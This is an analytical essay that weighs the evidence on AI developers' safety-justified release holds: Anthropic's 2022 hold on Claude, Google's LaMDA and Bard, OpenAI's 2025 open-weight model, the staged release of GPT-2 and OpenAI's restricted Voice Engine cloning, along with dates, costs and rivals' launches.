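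There is also some early evidence about motive. In a 2022 paper, written when Anthropic was about a year old, its staff warned that profit and prestige would push companies to deploy large models while still very unsure what the models could do. The warning was general and did not concern a decision about Claude, but it makes it less likely that Anthropic invented its worry about competition after ChatGPT came out.

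### Three accounts of the decision

Anthropic first gave its own account on 8 March 2023, in the long essay *Core views on AI safety*. In only two sentences, it says that it trained Claude in spring 2022, put research first and deployed once the gap to public models had narrowed. Those sentences end a paragraph explaining that Anthropic rarely publishes its work on making models more capable because it does not want to speed up progress in AI. Anthropic therefore gave research as its reason for the hold, but did so while discussing its worry about racing.

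Four months later, in the Fortune interview, Amodei did not mention the hold, even when asked what made Claude different. The interviewer did not ask about 2022, so the omission is only slight evidence that he did not yet present the hold as proof of Anthropic's character.

A fuller story came in 2024 from Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, an article for TIME magazine based on three days at the company and interviews with Amodei and nine senior employees. In this version, Anthropic had just finished training the chatbot in summer 2022. Amodei was worried about setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he kept it back and continued internal safety testing. Perrigo judged that the decision "likely" cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him that he suspected it was the right thing to do, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". (Salesforce, whose chief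 executive owns TIME, has invested in Anthropic, as the article disclosed.)

In February 2026, Amodei told the story on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast. According to NDTV, he said that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. In his account, once another company had released a chatbot, the race had begun and Anthropic could release its own. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and thought it had probably gained the world a few months.

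| | Essay, March 2023 | TIME article, 2024 | Podcast, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Spring 2022 | Just finished in summer 2022 | Early version in 2022, before ChatGPT |
| Reason for the hold | Safety research came first | Fear of a race, and more safety testing | Fear of an arms race, with too little time to build safely |
| What ended it | A smaller gap to public models | Not stated | Another company's release |
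| Cost | Not stated | "Likely" billions of dollars | Probably the lead in consumer AI |

Both training dates could be right if Anthropic finished pre-training in spring and post-training in summer. But Perrigo placed the decision about three months before ChatGPT, around the end of August. Claude's release on 14 March 2023 came 196 days after 30 August, compared with 287 to 378 days counting from spring. That difference affects whether Claude could have come out before ChatGPT.

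A hold for research or testing should end when the work is done, whereas a hold to avoid a race should end when someone else starts one. None of the accounts mentions a study that had to finish or a test that Claude had to pass. The essay and the podcast both link the end of the hold to other companies' releases. Avoiding a race was therefore probably the main reason, and the essay's mention of research mostly describes what Anthropic did with Claude during the hold.

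The claimed cost of the decision has grown with each account. This need not be dishonest, because the value of being first became clearer as the market grew. But the later figures reflect what the decision turned out to cost, which Anthropic could not have known at the time.

### Statements made before and after the outcome

If Anthropic had announced in August 2022 that it was holding back an impressive chatbot to avoid a race, the announcement would probably not have been an excuse for being behind schedule, since few customers were waiting for a chatbot. By 2023, any company with a chatbot in its laboratory had a motive to say that it could have released one first.

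The likelihood ratio measures how strongly each kind of statement supports the conclusion that a company held a model back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of companies that really held a model back would make the early announcement, and 2 per cent of those that did not would also make it. The ratio is 10, and someone who started at even odds should become 91 per cent confident that the company held the model back. If 80 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second would make the later claim, the ratio is 2, and the same person should be only 67 per cent confident. Honest people also misremember. Someone who knows how events turned out can easily recall having foreseen them, or recall one clear reason for a decision that had several.

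By this standard, even the March 2023 essay is a retrospective account. Anthropic published it 98 days after ChatGPT came out and six days before its own launch, when it was trying to win customers. Still, it deserves more weight than the 2024 and 2026 versions. It doesn't claim that the hold was a sacrifice, and it mentions the hold in the middle of a discussion of something else, where a boast would be unlikely. Dozens of employees would also have known if the story was false.

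Some people outside the company would have known too. Anthropic wrote in a later policy document that it had given selected safety and societal-impact researchers access to Claude since 2022, before selling it. The hold was therefore a case of restricted access for at least part of the period. Claude was also usable that year, although Anthropic did not give the month access began.

The closest thing to a contemporaneous record of the policy is a second-hand account. A writer who discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, recalled long afterwards his impression that the company would build models at or near the frontier for research, release only second-best ones, and wait for others to go first. He was not speaking for Anthropic. If he remembered the date and substance correctly, Anthropic did not invent the policy as an excuse after ChatGPT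 came out first.

Amodei said on the podcast that the decision was "well documented". The public documents about it date from March 2023 or later. No minutes, messages or launch plans from summer 2022 appear to have become public. One of Amodei's internal messages reached the press in 2025, but it was about taking investment from Gulf states.

### Whether Anthropic could have launched in 2022

The hold delayed a release only if Anthropic had something to release and a way to run it for customers. The chat assistant of April 2022 suggests that the company had at least a rough product. The evidence on serving capacity is thinner. Anthropic ran its chat interface for a small group of paid workers, and at one stage roughly 20 people produced about 80 per cent of the data. When the team had the model write several replies, usually 16, and show only the best, the workers pointed out that it was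 slower, and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate.

Anthropic had about 50 staff. It may have had the money for servers, since Perrigo reported that the cryptocurrency firm FTX had invested $500 million in the company, but that does not show that Anthropic had reserved any. No public account mentions a planned launch date, price or customer for summer 2022. *Constitutional AI* credits staff for work on pre-training, reinforcement learning, evaluations and human feedback, but a research paper would list those jobs whether or not anyone else was building a product.

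A small launch would have needed much less. Stanford HAI's *AI Spring* (2023) describes Anthropic's March 2023 release as invitation-only and lists an API for Claude and a lighter, cheaper version called Claude Instant. Anthropic might have managed something similar in 2022 with few servers and a short list of customers.

By Amodei's account, Anthropic no longer had a reason to hold Claude back once a rival had released a chatbot. Claude came out 104 days after ChatGPT. The table uses those 104 days as a rough estimate of how long Anthropic would have needed to launch Claude in 2022 once the model was ready.

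| Model ready | Release without the hold | Actual release | Attributable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2022, the end of spring | 12 September 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 183 days |
| 30 August 2022, from the TIME article | 12 December 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 92 days |

Under this assumption, the launch work would have taken equally long without the hold, so the delay attributable to the hold is the time between the model being ready and ChatGPT's release, or three to six months. The full interval from training to release is longer because its last 104 days were ordinary launch work.

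The estimate is probably somewhat high. By December 2022 Anthropic had worked on Claude for longer, and ChatGPT had shown that people wanted such a product. The company might have needed 200 days if it had started from nothing in the summer. The delay would then fall to 87 days in the first row and to zero in the second, where Claude would not have been ready before March anyway. But if Anthropic had been willing to give a rough version to a few paying programmers within weeks, the delay would be longer than the table shows.

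The end date is also slightly uncertain. The essay of 8 March describes Claude's deployment as already under way, six days before the public announcement, so some users probably had access earlier and the hold was shorter for them.

### The hold as a costly signal

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner made the strongest public case for taking the hold seriously in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 CSET brief on costly signals. Their language model case study compares OpenAI's publication of the GPT-4 system card with Anthropic's delay of Claude. They argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the hasty corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have provoked. They classed the possible revenue it gave up as an installment cost that it could not recover over time, and judged that it meant to promote better industry norms, not to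 win the money back through a larger market share. Toner was then on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, so she had no obvious commercial reason to flatter Anthropic.

A company can write a system card with little effort, but it may lose a market if it gives up the chance to launch first. If Anthropic had a product it could have sold, its decision not to release it is better evidence of its priorities than any document it could have published at the time.

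But the hold does not fit the brief's definition of a costly signal well. Under that definition, backing down must carry a penalty, and Anthropic had made no public promise in 2022, so it could have released Claude that September without embarrassment. The hold also became public only in March 2023, when it was ending, so rivals and governments could not have responded to it earlier, and it could not have reassured competitors who might otherwise have hurried. It can still be evidence of what Anthropic's managers were like in 2022.

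How much restraint Anthropic showed also depends on how much it expected to lose when it decided. Perrigo wrote that Amodei knew Claude could bring fame and fortune, but he wrote it after ChatGPT had brought both to OpenAI. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic thought in 2022 that launching first had a 5 per cent chance of being worth $2 billion. Its expected loss from waiting would then have been $100 million, a large sum for a company of 50 people but much less than $2 billion. A developer that gives up $100 million in expectation has shown less restraint than one that knowingly gives up $2 billion, even if both end up losing the same amount.

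Some of the cost may also have been recoverable, contrary to the CSET brief. Perrigo reported that many people concerned with AI safety saw the hold as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told him that the company's essential bet was that safer technology makes more money. Amodei said in the Fortune interview that many early customers were businesses that cared about predictable behaviour. If a reputation for caution attracted such customers, Anthropic got back part of what it gave up. None of this shows that Anthropic planned it, and a reputation was an uncertain reward in 2022, when hardly anybody knew about the hold.

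### Whether the hold slowed the race

Even if the hold was real and cost Anthropic money, it may not have slowed the race. It would have done so only if, without the hold, Claude would have come out before ChatGPT and spurred other companies as ChatGPT did.

Claude's likely launch date depends on which training date is right. If preparing the launch took 104 days, a model ready at the end of May would have come out 79 days before ChatGPT, and Amodei's "few months" is about right. A model ready at the end of August would have come out nearly two weeks after ChatGPT, so holding it back would have gained no time. With the August date, the hold could have gained three months only if Anthropic would otherwise have launched Claude almost immediately.

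It is also doubtful that Claude would have had the same effect. ChatGPT was free and open to the public, and the enormous response pushed Google and others to hurry. An invitation-only service from a little-known startup might have attracted mainly specialists. The specialists at OpenAI and Google were the people most likely to start racing, but Amodei said on the podcast that a couple of other companies could already see how powerful such models were, so Anthropic's release might have mattered less to these specialists than to the public.

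One participant in an online discussion of Anthropic's policies speculated that Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. The participant estimated a chance of about 30 per cent that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because somebody had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. Another participant replied that OpenAI, not Anthropic, chose to release a chatbot to the public, and that a model known only to rivals creates less pressure than a public product.

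The leak theory, if true, is a stronger objection to building Claude than to withholding it. If Anthropic had released Claude, OpenAI would have learned at least as much, and sooner. A leak would have reduced the benefit of withholding Claude, possibly to nothing, but withholding it would not have made the race worse than releasing it.

Anthropic withheld access to the model but published much of its method, including the main technique. By April 2022 it had explained how to train a chat assistant on human preferences, reported that the training improved large models' scores on most standard tests, and put its helpfulness data online. Bai and colleagues argued in their paper that other researchers needed such data and that the usual worries about misuse did not apply to it. OpenAI was already using similar methods for InstructGPT, so it may have learned little from the paper.

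A separate dispute concerns whether the hold was a one-off decision or part of a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly understood that Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, as did the writer who spoke with Amodei in October 2022. The dispute broke out after the March 2024 release of Claude 3, which Perrigo described as, by some measures, the most capable public system at the time. Some Anthropic employees said there had never been an explicit commitment, only strategic priorities. Others recalled the idea as widespread inside the company in 2022. When one person asked directly, Anthropic reportedly answered that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art.

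The disagreement casts little doubt on the hold itself, because a company can hold back one model without promising to hold back the next. It matters more to anyone who uses the hold to predict Anthropic's later behaviour. In the March 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that it planned to make "externally legible commitments" in the near future about when it would develop more capable models, which suggests that it had not yet made any that outsiders could check.

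## Rivals' release dates: did holds end when competitors launched?

Anthropic openly tied the end of its hold on Claude to other companies' progress. Developers more often name a safety problem, such as false answers or unfinished tests, which another company's launch doesn't fix. If such a developer releases its model soon after a rival does, without adding any safeguards, something besides safety probably influenced the date. If it keeps waiting while the rival wins customers, its claim becomes more credible, because waiting has become more expensive.

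A quick response to a rival is also some evidence in the developer's favour, because nobody can train and test a large model in a few days. A company that answers a rival within a week already had a model nearly ready. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and overtook it on a widely used ranking. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that some commentators suspect American developers of keeping trained models in reserve for such moments. The timing fits this suspicion, but no public evidence confirms it. A developer that kept a model in reserve could have released it earlier, but it would have been waiting for a commercial reason, not for safety.

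### How often launches coincide by chance

Model launches are so frequent that a rival's will often fall near the end of a hold by chance. The data behind GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* cover 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's release dates in the EU and the UK with its American release date and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. Of 68 such cases, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as limited computing capacity or a product that wasn't ready.

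The comparison uses each model's American release date to estimate when it would have launched in Europe without a Europe-specific delay. A safety hold usually delays a model everywhere at once, so the same comparison would miss it. But the dataset does show how frequent releases are. Four companies made 375 in eight years, or about one every eight days.

If rivals' launches arrive at random, one every 8 days on average, the chance that a given fortnight contains at least one is 1 − e^(−14/8), or about 83 per cent. Suppose also that when a rival's launch does prompt a release, the release follows within a fortnight 90 per cent of the time. Finding a rival launch in the fortnight before a release then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.83, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence that the rival prompted the release. If an outsider counts only major launches, and those come every 90 days on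 average, the chance of a coincidence falls to 14 per cent and the ratio rises to about 6.

Real launches also bunch together. Companies time them around each other's events, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-4o the day before Google's developer conference in May 2024. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, offers a theory of why this happens. A developer's profit in the model is

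profit = e^(−rt) × value of the model at time t × market share

where r measures how much less the developer values later profits. Waiting improves the model, but the first to launch takes the larger share of the market. In Qi's worked example that share is 70 per cent. A developer without rivals would wait 2.40 units of time, until the model reached 91 per cent of its best possible quality. Two equally fast rivals would both launch at 0.38, when their models had reached only 32 per cent.

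Qi's paper is a preliminary draft that has not been peer reviewed. Its most striking example is the claim that four leading models came out within six days in November 2025, but the dates in the paper run from 12 to 24 November.

The theory also predicts that if one developer is faster than the other, it will launch early and take the larger share. The slower one then gains nothing by hurrying, so it waits until the date it would have chosen without competition. A developer that keeps waiting after a rival launches may therefore be careful about safety, or may have lost the race and be improving its product.

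### When a rival's launch makes release safer

A developer can have a sound safety reason to end a hold after a rival launches, because the launch can reduce the marginal risk of its own model, meaning the risk the model adds to what already exists. If criminals can already download a model that helps them write malicious software, withholding an equally able one protects few people. The same argument arose over voice cloning, where competitors already sold similar tools.

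In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks took rivals' models into account in some way. For example, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 says the company may relax its safeguards if another developer has a highly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promises to acknowledge the change publicly.

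To make that judgement, a company has to know how capable the rival's model is, how strong its safeguards are, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find this out reliably. Some harms also grow with the number of users, whatever rivals do. For example, a second chatbot that gives bad medical advice will reach people who never used the first. A rival's launch is therefore a better reason to release a model that might help criminals than to release one that misleads its own users.

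A developer can also learn how dangerous its own model is from a rival's launch. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each choose whether to launch now or test privately and launch later. If one launches, everyone learns whether its product is safe. Because rival systems resemble each other, the company that waited also learns something about its own product. Some companies therefore hold back to learn from a rival's experience, and others launch too early for fear of missing out. To an outsider, a company that launches after a rival could have been waiting to learn or could be rushing to avoid missing out. The model assumes that a company can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe.

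### Google's LaMDA and Bard

Google announced LaMDA, a model built for open-ended conversation, in May 2021. It let some people try limited demonstrations in 2022 but did not offer a general chatbot. Google launched Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Date | Event | Distance from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2021 | Google unveils LaMDA | 561 days before |
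| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| December 2022 | Google's executives defend waiting | Within a month |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard | 68 days after |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard through a waiting list | 111 days after |

At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Google was worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Entrepreneur also quoted Dean as saying that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products". Both articles relied on CNBC's report of the meeting, so they count as one source.

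While LaMDA was still unreleased, a former Google engineer called ethical concerns the most important reason for withholding it and said that managers genuinely worried about such models falling into the wrong hands. That concern is about misuse by others, whereas Pichai and Dean spoke mostly about Google's own mistakes.

Google then hurried. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* recounts a New York Times report that management declared a "code red" and that Pichai moved several teams to speed up AI development. Bard's first promotional demonstration, in February, included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, the kind of error Google had given as its reason for waiting. Mollman (2023) called the demonstration "demoralizing" and reported that employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans at a meeting on 2 March.

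As precautions, Google gave Bard to selected testers before the March opening and then admitted the public gradually, but it had not fixed the errors. Fortune (2023) reported in June 2023 that Pichai still described the company as moving cautiously because AI makes mistakes. He gave the example of a parent asking about a child's dose of Tylenol, where he said there was no room for error. Google evidently held that view while running a public chatbot, so worry about errors alone had not kept LaMDA off the market.

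Pichai has since put more weight on quality. According to NDTV, he said at the Dreamforce conference in October 2025 that Google's chatbot had not reached a level at which people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product". He added that in a different world Google would probably have launched "maybe a few months down the line". If he meant three to six months after ChatGPT, Google would have launched between the end of February and the end of May 2023. Bard opened during that period, so on this reading ChatGPT brought the launch forward by at most about ten weeks, and perhaps not at all.

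That estimate depends on Pichai's memory, and the reported code red suggests a larger effect. Either way, the evidence points to concerns about both quality and reputation, with safety as part of each. ChatGPT also changed the reputational risk. Once millions of people were using a chatbot that made things up, releasing another with the same flaw was less embarrassing than before, and not having a chatbot had become embarrassing.

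LaMDA's eighteen months on display could also have a commercial explanation. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in a 1986 paper that when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, announcing it before it goes on sale (a "preannouncement") can persuade buyers to wait for it instead of choosing a rival's. An AI developer may also announce a product early to impress investors and recruits. In Qi's model, a developer with a strong system may publish a research paper before selling anything, because a weak developer would have less to show.

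An announcement that a model is too risky to release could serve the same purpose, since it advertises the model and explains why nobody can buy it. A company that announces a date and a price risks embarrassment if the product never arrives. Google gave neither for a LaMDA chatbot, so it risked little by showing the model. Its caution may still have been sincere, but the publicity gave it some of the benefits of a launch without the risks.

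Google also faced little pressure to release before ChatGPT. The writer gwern argued in March 2023 that OpenAI had faced no genuine competition in 2020 and 2021, because companies with comparable models were not releasing them. A developer loses little by holding a release while its competitors are also waiting, so Google's waiting is most informative about its priorities from December 2022 onward, when it had much more to lose.

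### OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025

In 2025, OpenAI twice postponed the release of its first open-weight language model in years (a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The June delay was unrelated to safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" and needed more time. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* points out that he never explained what it was.

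The July delay was a safety hold. Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week but needed time for additional safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He also said that once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back", according to Gizmodo (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported a similar remark by Aidan Clark, who led the research. Being unable to recall the weights is a good reason to test an open model more thoroughly than one a company runs on its own servers and can switch off.

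Altman posted the announcement on the evening of Friday 11 July in California, when it was already Saturday in Asia, so some articles date it to 11 July and others to 12 July. Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 11 July. Willison (2025) listed open-weight releases by two other Chinese developers, Qwen and Z.ai, on 21, 22, 25, 28, 29 and 30 July. OpenAI released its model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

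OpenAI's July hold may have been a response to Kimi K2. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, linked the delay to OpenAI's difficulty in keeping pace with Chinese open models. A company that had promised an impressive model might well want to improve it after seeing a stronger rival. OpenAI also had a reason to avoid a week when many models came out. *Racing to Release* (2026), a statistical study of models that developers had adapted from existing open ones, found that these models received less recognition when many similar ones were released at the same time.

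The shared date is weak evidence, however. Chinese developers released notable open models on at least seven days that month, so an announcement on a random day had almost a one in four chance of coinciding with one. OpenAI would also have had less than two days to examine Kimi K2 and change its plans, unless it knew about the release in advance. A delay would also have done little to avoid competition, because the rest of July was just as crowded.

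OpenAI's published safety work fits the stated reason better. Its researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user could do with downloaded weights. The retrained model still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "high" risk level. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than existing open models. Those models included Kimi K2, so OpenAI must have done at least some of this testing after the hold began.

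The planned launch week began on 14 July, so the hold lasted 18 to 22 days. BGR noted that reports of an imminent launch had appeared before Altman's post, so his word is not the only evidence of the plan. The whole period counts as attributable delay only if the model itself was finished, and the unexplained research result from June leaves some doubt about that. Still, this hold is better supported than Google's because it outlasted several rival launches, OpenAI did relevant work during it, and it had a specific reason that applied to this kind of release.

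Competition may nevertheless explain why OpenAI wanted to release an open model in the first place. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that companies are less likely to open-source a model the further it leads its rivals. When rivals catch up, a company loses fewer sales by giving its model away, and the release adds less to the risk of misuse. An outsider who sees only the release can't tell which of these changes mattered to the company.

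### Comparing the dates

Anyone checking a hold against rivals' launches can follow four steps.

1. Record when the hold began, the reason given, and any condition that the developer set for release.
2. Decide what would count as a comparable rival product before searching for one, and then record its release date. With a launch every eight days, somebody who chooses afterwards will nearly always find a match.
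3. Record when the developer finished each new safeguard or test.
4. Record when each group of users got access, since partners may have had the model long before the public.

| Order of events | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Hold, new safeguards, release, with no comparable launch | Supports the safety claim, if the product was otherwise ready |
| Hold, rival's launch, new safeguards, release | Gives the claim some support, but the developer may also have been improving the product |
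| Hold, rival's launch, release without new safeguards | Safety was probably not the only reason, unless the rival's product lowered the added risk |
| Hold, new safeguards, rival's launch, release | Something other than the safeguards set the final date |
| Rival's launch, hold, release | Competition may have caused the delay, especially if the product improved during it |

The table does not suit holds meant to avoid starting a race, such as the one on Claude, because an honest developer could end such a hold after a rival's launch without adding any safeguards.

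The dates when developers finished their safeguards are the hardest to establish. Companies usually publish their safety documents on release day, so readers can't tell from the publication date whether the work ended the day before or two months earlier. The documents sometimes contain clues, such as a comparison with a rival's model, which the developer must have run after it got access to that model.

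## Comparable products already available: GPT-2 and voice cloning

If a developer has never released a product, outsiders can't compare release dates, but they can look at what other companies sold in the meantime and what the developer sold from the same technology. Similar products on sale elsewhere show that the technology worked and had buyers, so the developer was probably giving something up by waiting. Those products also lower the marginal risk of releasing the developer's own. If the developer was already selling part of the technology, its safety claim can apply only to the part it withheld.

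### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had trained four versions but at first published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It then released the rest in order of size. OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), describes this "staged release".

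| 2019 | OpenAI's release | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | The developers of GROVER, a similar model, keep back its larger versions |
| June | | A student in Munich announces a full-size copy |
| August | 774 million | Students at Brown University release a full-size copy |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | |

The attributable delay is unusually easy to estimate for GPT-2. OpenAI released the model as free downloadable files, so the release needed no servers, pricing or marketing plan. All four versions existed in February, and Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI staggered their release because of worries about misuse. Without those worries, the largest version would probably have come out in February too, so nearly all of its nine-month delay was attributable to safety. But OpenAI was not selling any version, so it lost no sales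 by waiting, and the delay was hardly a costly signal.

Other people soon built copies of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a full-size copy in about a week on computers that Google lent him. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he wrote that the project had taken him around 200 hours and cost €600 to €800. He planned to release the copy on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, but he decided against it after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown released their own copy in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google also supplied. They argued that if two students with no experience of language modelling could copy GPT-2, many other people could too.

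Earlier in August, OpenAI had reported talking to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had yet published a full-size version. Some developers had adopted a similar staged release. The lack of a comparable public model that summer was thus partly a result of OpenAI's hold and did not show that others were unable to build one.

The Brown students' post mentions OpenAI's August release, so they published after it. Even if they waited until 31 August, anyone could download a full-size model for the last 66 days of OpenAI's hold. OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger models had come out since August, but said it had kept to its plan to give the AI community a test case of a full staged release. By then the hold no longer kept the ability from the public, so it had become a demonstration of staged release. A leak can also make a hold ineffective. According to *The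 Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered access to the model online.

OpenAI and its partners used the nine months for research. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the size below that, so the last increase in size added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI also monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage had prompted those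 discussions, so OpenAI's warning may have contributed to the interest in misuse.

The lack of misuse could mean that the hold worked or that it was unnecessary. The Brown copy is a partial test, because it had made a full-size model public for more than two months by November, when OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse. An earlier release would therefore probably have caused little visible harm. But OpenAI could not have known that in February, and it admitted that it could not easily observe the most capable attackers, such as governments.

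### What OpenAI sold from Voice Engine

Voice Engine is harder to judge, because OpenAI withheld one use of the model while selling another. OpenAI built the model in late 2022. It reads a text aloud in a person's voice, using a 15-second recording of that person. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company trained it on recordings paired with transcripts to predict how different kinds of speaker would say a sentence. To produce speech, the model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until the result resembles the sample. It needs no further training for a new speaker.

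OpenAI used Voice Engine for ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023. In November it added a text-to-speech service to its API with six preset voices, each made from a 15-second sample by a professional actor. Willison (2024) wrote in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* that he was surprised, because he had assumed the company's flagship voices needed much longer recordings.

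OpenAI was therefore already selling cloned voices, but it chose whose voices to clone and did not let customers supply their own samples.

| Use of the technology | Who had access | When |
|---|---|---|
| Preset voices in ChatGPT | ChatGPT users | From September 2023 |
| Six preset voices in the API | Developers | From November 2023 |
| Cloning from a customer's sample | About 10 partners | From late 2023 |
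| Cloning from a customer's sample | "Eligible customers" | Broader access from December 2025 |
| Cloning from a customer's sample | Everybody | Not by October 2026 |

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (29 March 2024) announced that the company would preview "but not widely release this technology at this time". Taken literally, this claim is too broad, because any developer could already pay to use the technology with six voices.

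The products on sale also make it unlikely that OpenAI held back voice cloning because the model was unfinished or servers were short. They show that the model worked and that OpenAI had servers and a billing system for it. The model needs no training for each speaker, so an hour of speech in a customer's voice should take about as much computing as an hour in a preset one. For GPT-4, outsiders can't rule out either explanation.

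### The launch planned for March 2024

The Japan Times (2024) reported that OpenAI told journalists in March it would offer the tool to as many as 100 developers, by application. By the end of the month about 10 had it. A spokesperson said OpenAI had scaled back after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives. BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which relied on reporting by TechCrunch, said the launch was planned for 7 March under the name Custom Voices. OpenAI had set prices and wanted developers whose apps had a "social benefit" or used the technology in innovative and responsible ways.

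Journalists heard about this plan before OpenAI dropped it, so outsiders have a nearly contemporaneous record of it. OpenAI did not mention the 100 developers in its posts of March and June 2024, and someone who read only those posts would think a small preview had been the plan all along.

The plan covered 100 developers with approved projects, not the general public, which also limits what OpenAI held back in March 2024. Outsiders can date the hold from 7 March for only about 90 developers. No launch date was known for anyone else, so outsiders can't calculate how long any delay lasted.

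OpenAI cited the risks of imitating people's voices in an election year as its reason. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024) noted that thousands of New Hampshire voters had just received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice. But both the election and the calls, which came before the state's January primary, were known when OpenAI was planning its March launch. It had also been discussing the risks with policymakers since the previous summer. Something in the feedback probably changed its mind in March, but OpenAI did not publish that feedback.

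The election also explains only part of the hold, since it was over in November 2024. In March 2025, OpenAI released a new speech model with preset voices only and wrote that it was exploring ways to let developers bring their own (*Introducing next-generation audio models in the API*, 2025). In May it was still testing Voice Engine with a limited group of partners. Salama's *Updates for developers building with voice* (2025) announced "broader access" to Custom Voices on 22 December 2025, 655 days after the planned launch and 412 days after the election. A general fear of misuse could still explain those later months, but that explanation is harder to test because the fear has no end date.

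As of October 2026, customers still had to go through OpenAI's sales team to clone a voice from a recording. The speaker had to read out a set phrase giving consent, and the system rejected the request if that voice did not match the sample. Each organisation could make at most 20 such voices. By contrast, any API customer could create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with a mid-range pitch, which is much less likely to copy a real person. In July, Finance.ua's *OpenAI запустила GPT-Live* reported that ChatGPT's latest voice model used preset voices and had protections against imitating a real person.

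### Voice cloning at other companies

Other companies were selling voice cloning throughout this period. When OpenAI announced its preview, some startups already offered it to the public and others only to selected businesses. One of them, ElevenLabs, had recently raised $80 million and counted more than 40 per cent of the Fortune 500 among its users, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). So OpenAI was letting a competitor build up a customer base in an existing market.

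OpenAI would have charged less for Voice Engine than ElevenLabs did for its service. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* cited TechCrunch's estimate of about $1 for an hour of speech, while ElevenLabs charged $11 a month for 100,000 characters. At 150 words a minute and six characters a word, an hour of speech is about 54,000 characters, which would have cost about $6 from ElevenLabs. BGR reported OpenAI's planned price as $15 per million "tokens" for standard voices, but it probably meant characters, since 54,000 characters at that rate would cost about 80 cents, close to TechCrunch's estimate.

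CCStartup (2024) reported that the fake Biden calls probably came from ElevenLabs' software, so OpenAI's decision to withhold its tool did not keep cloned voices out of the election. It could still have prevented some harm, because the tool's low price might have attracted more fraudsters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 fraudsters would use ElevenLabs at $6 an hour and 130 would use a cloning service at $1. OpenAI's release would then add 30 fraudsters.

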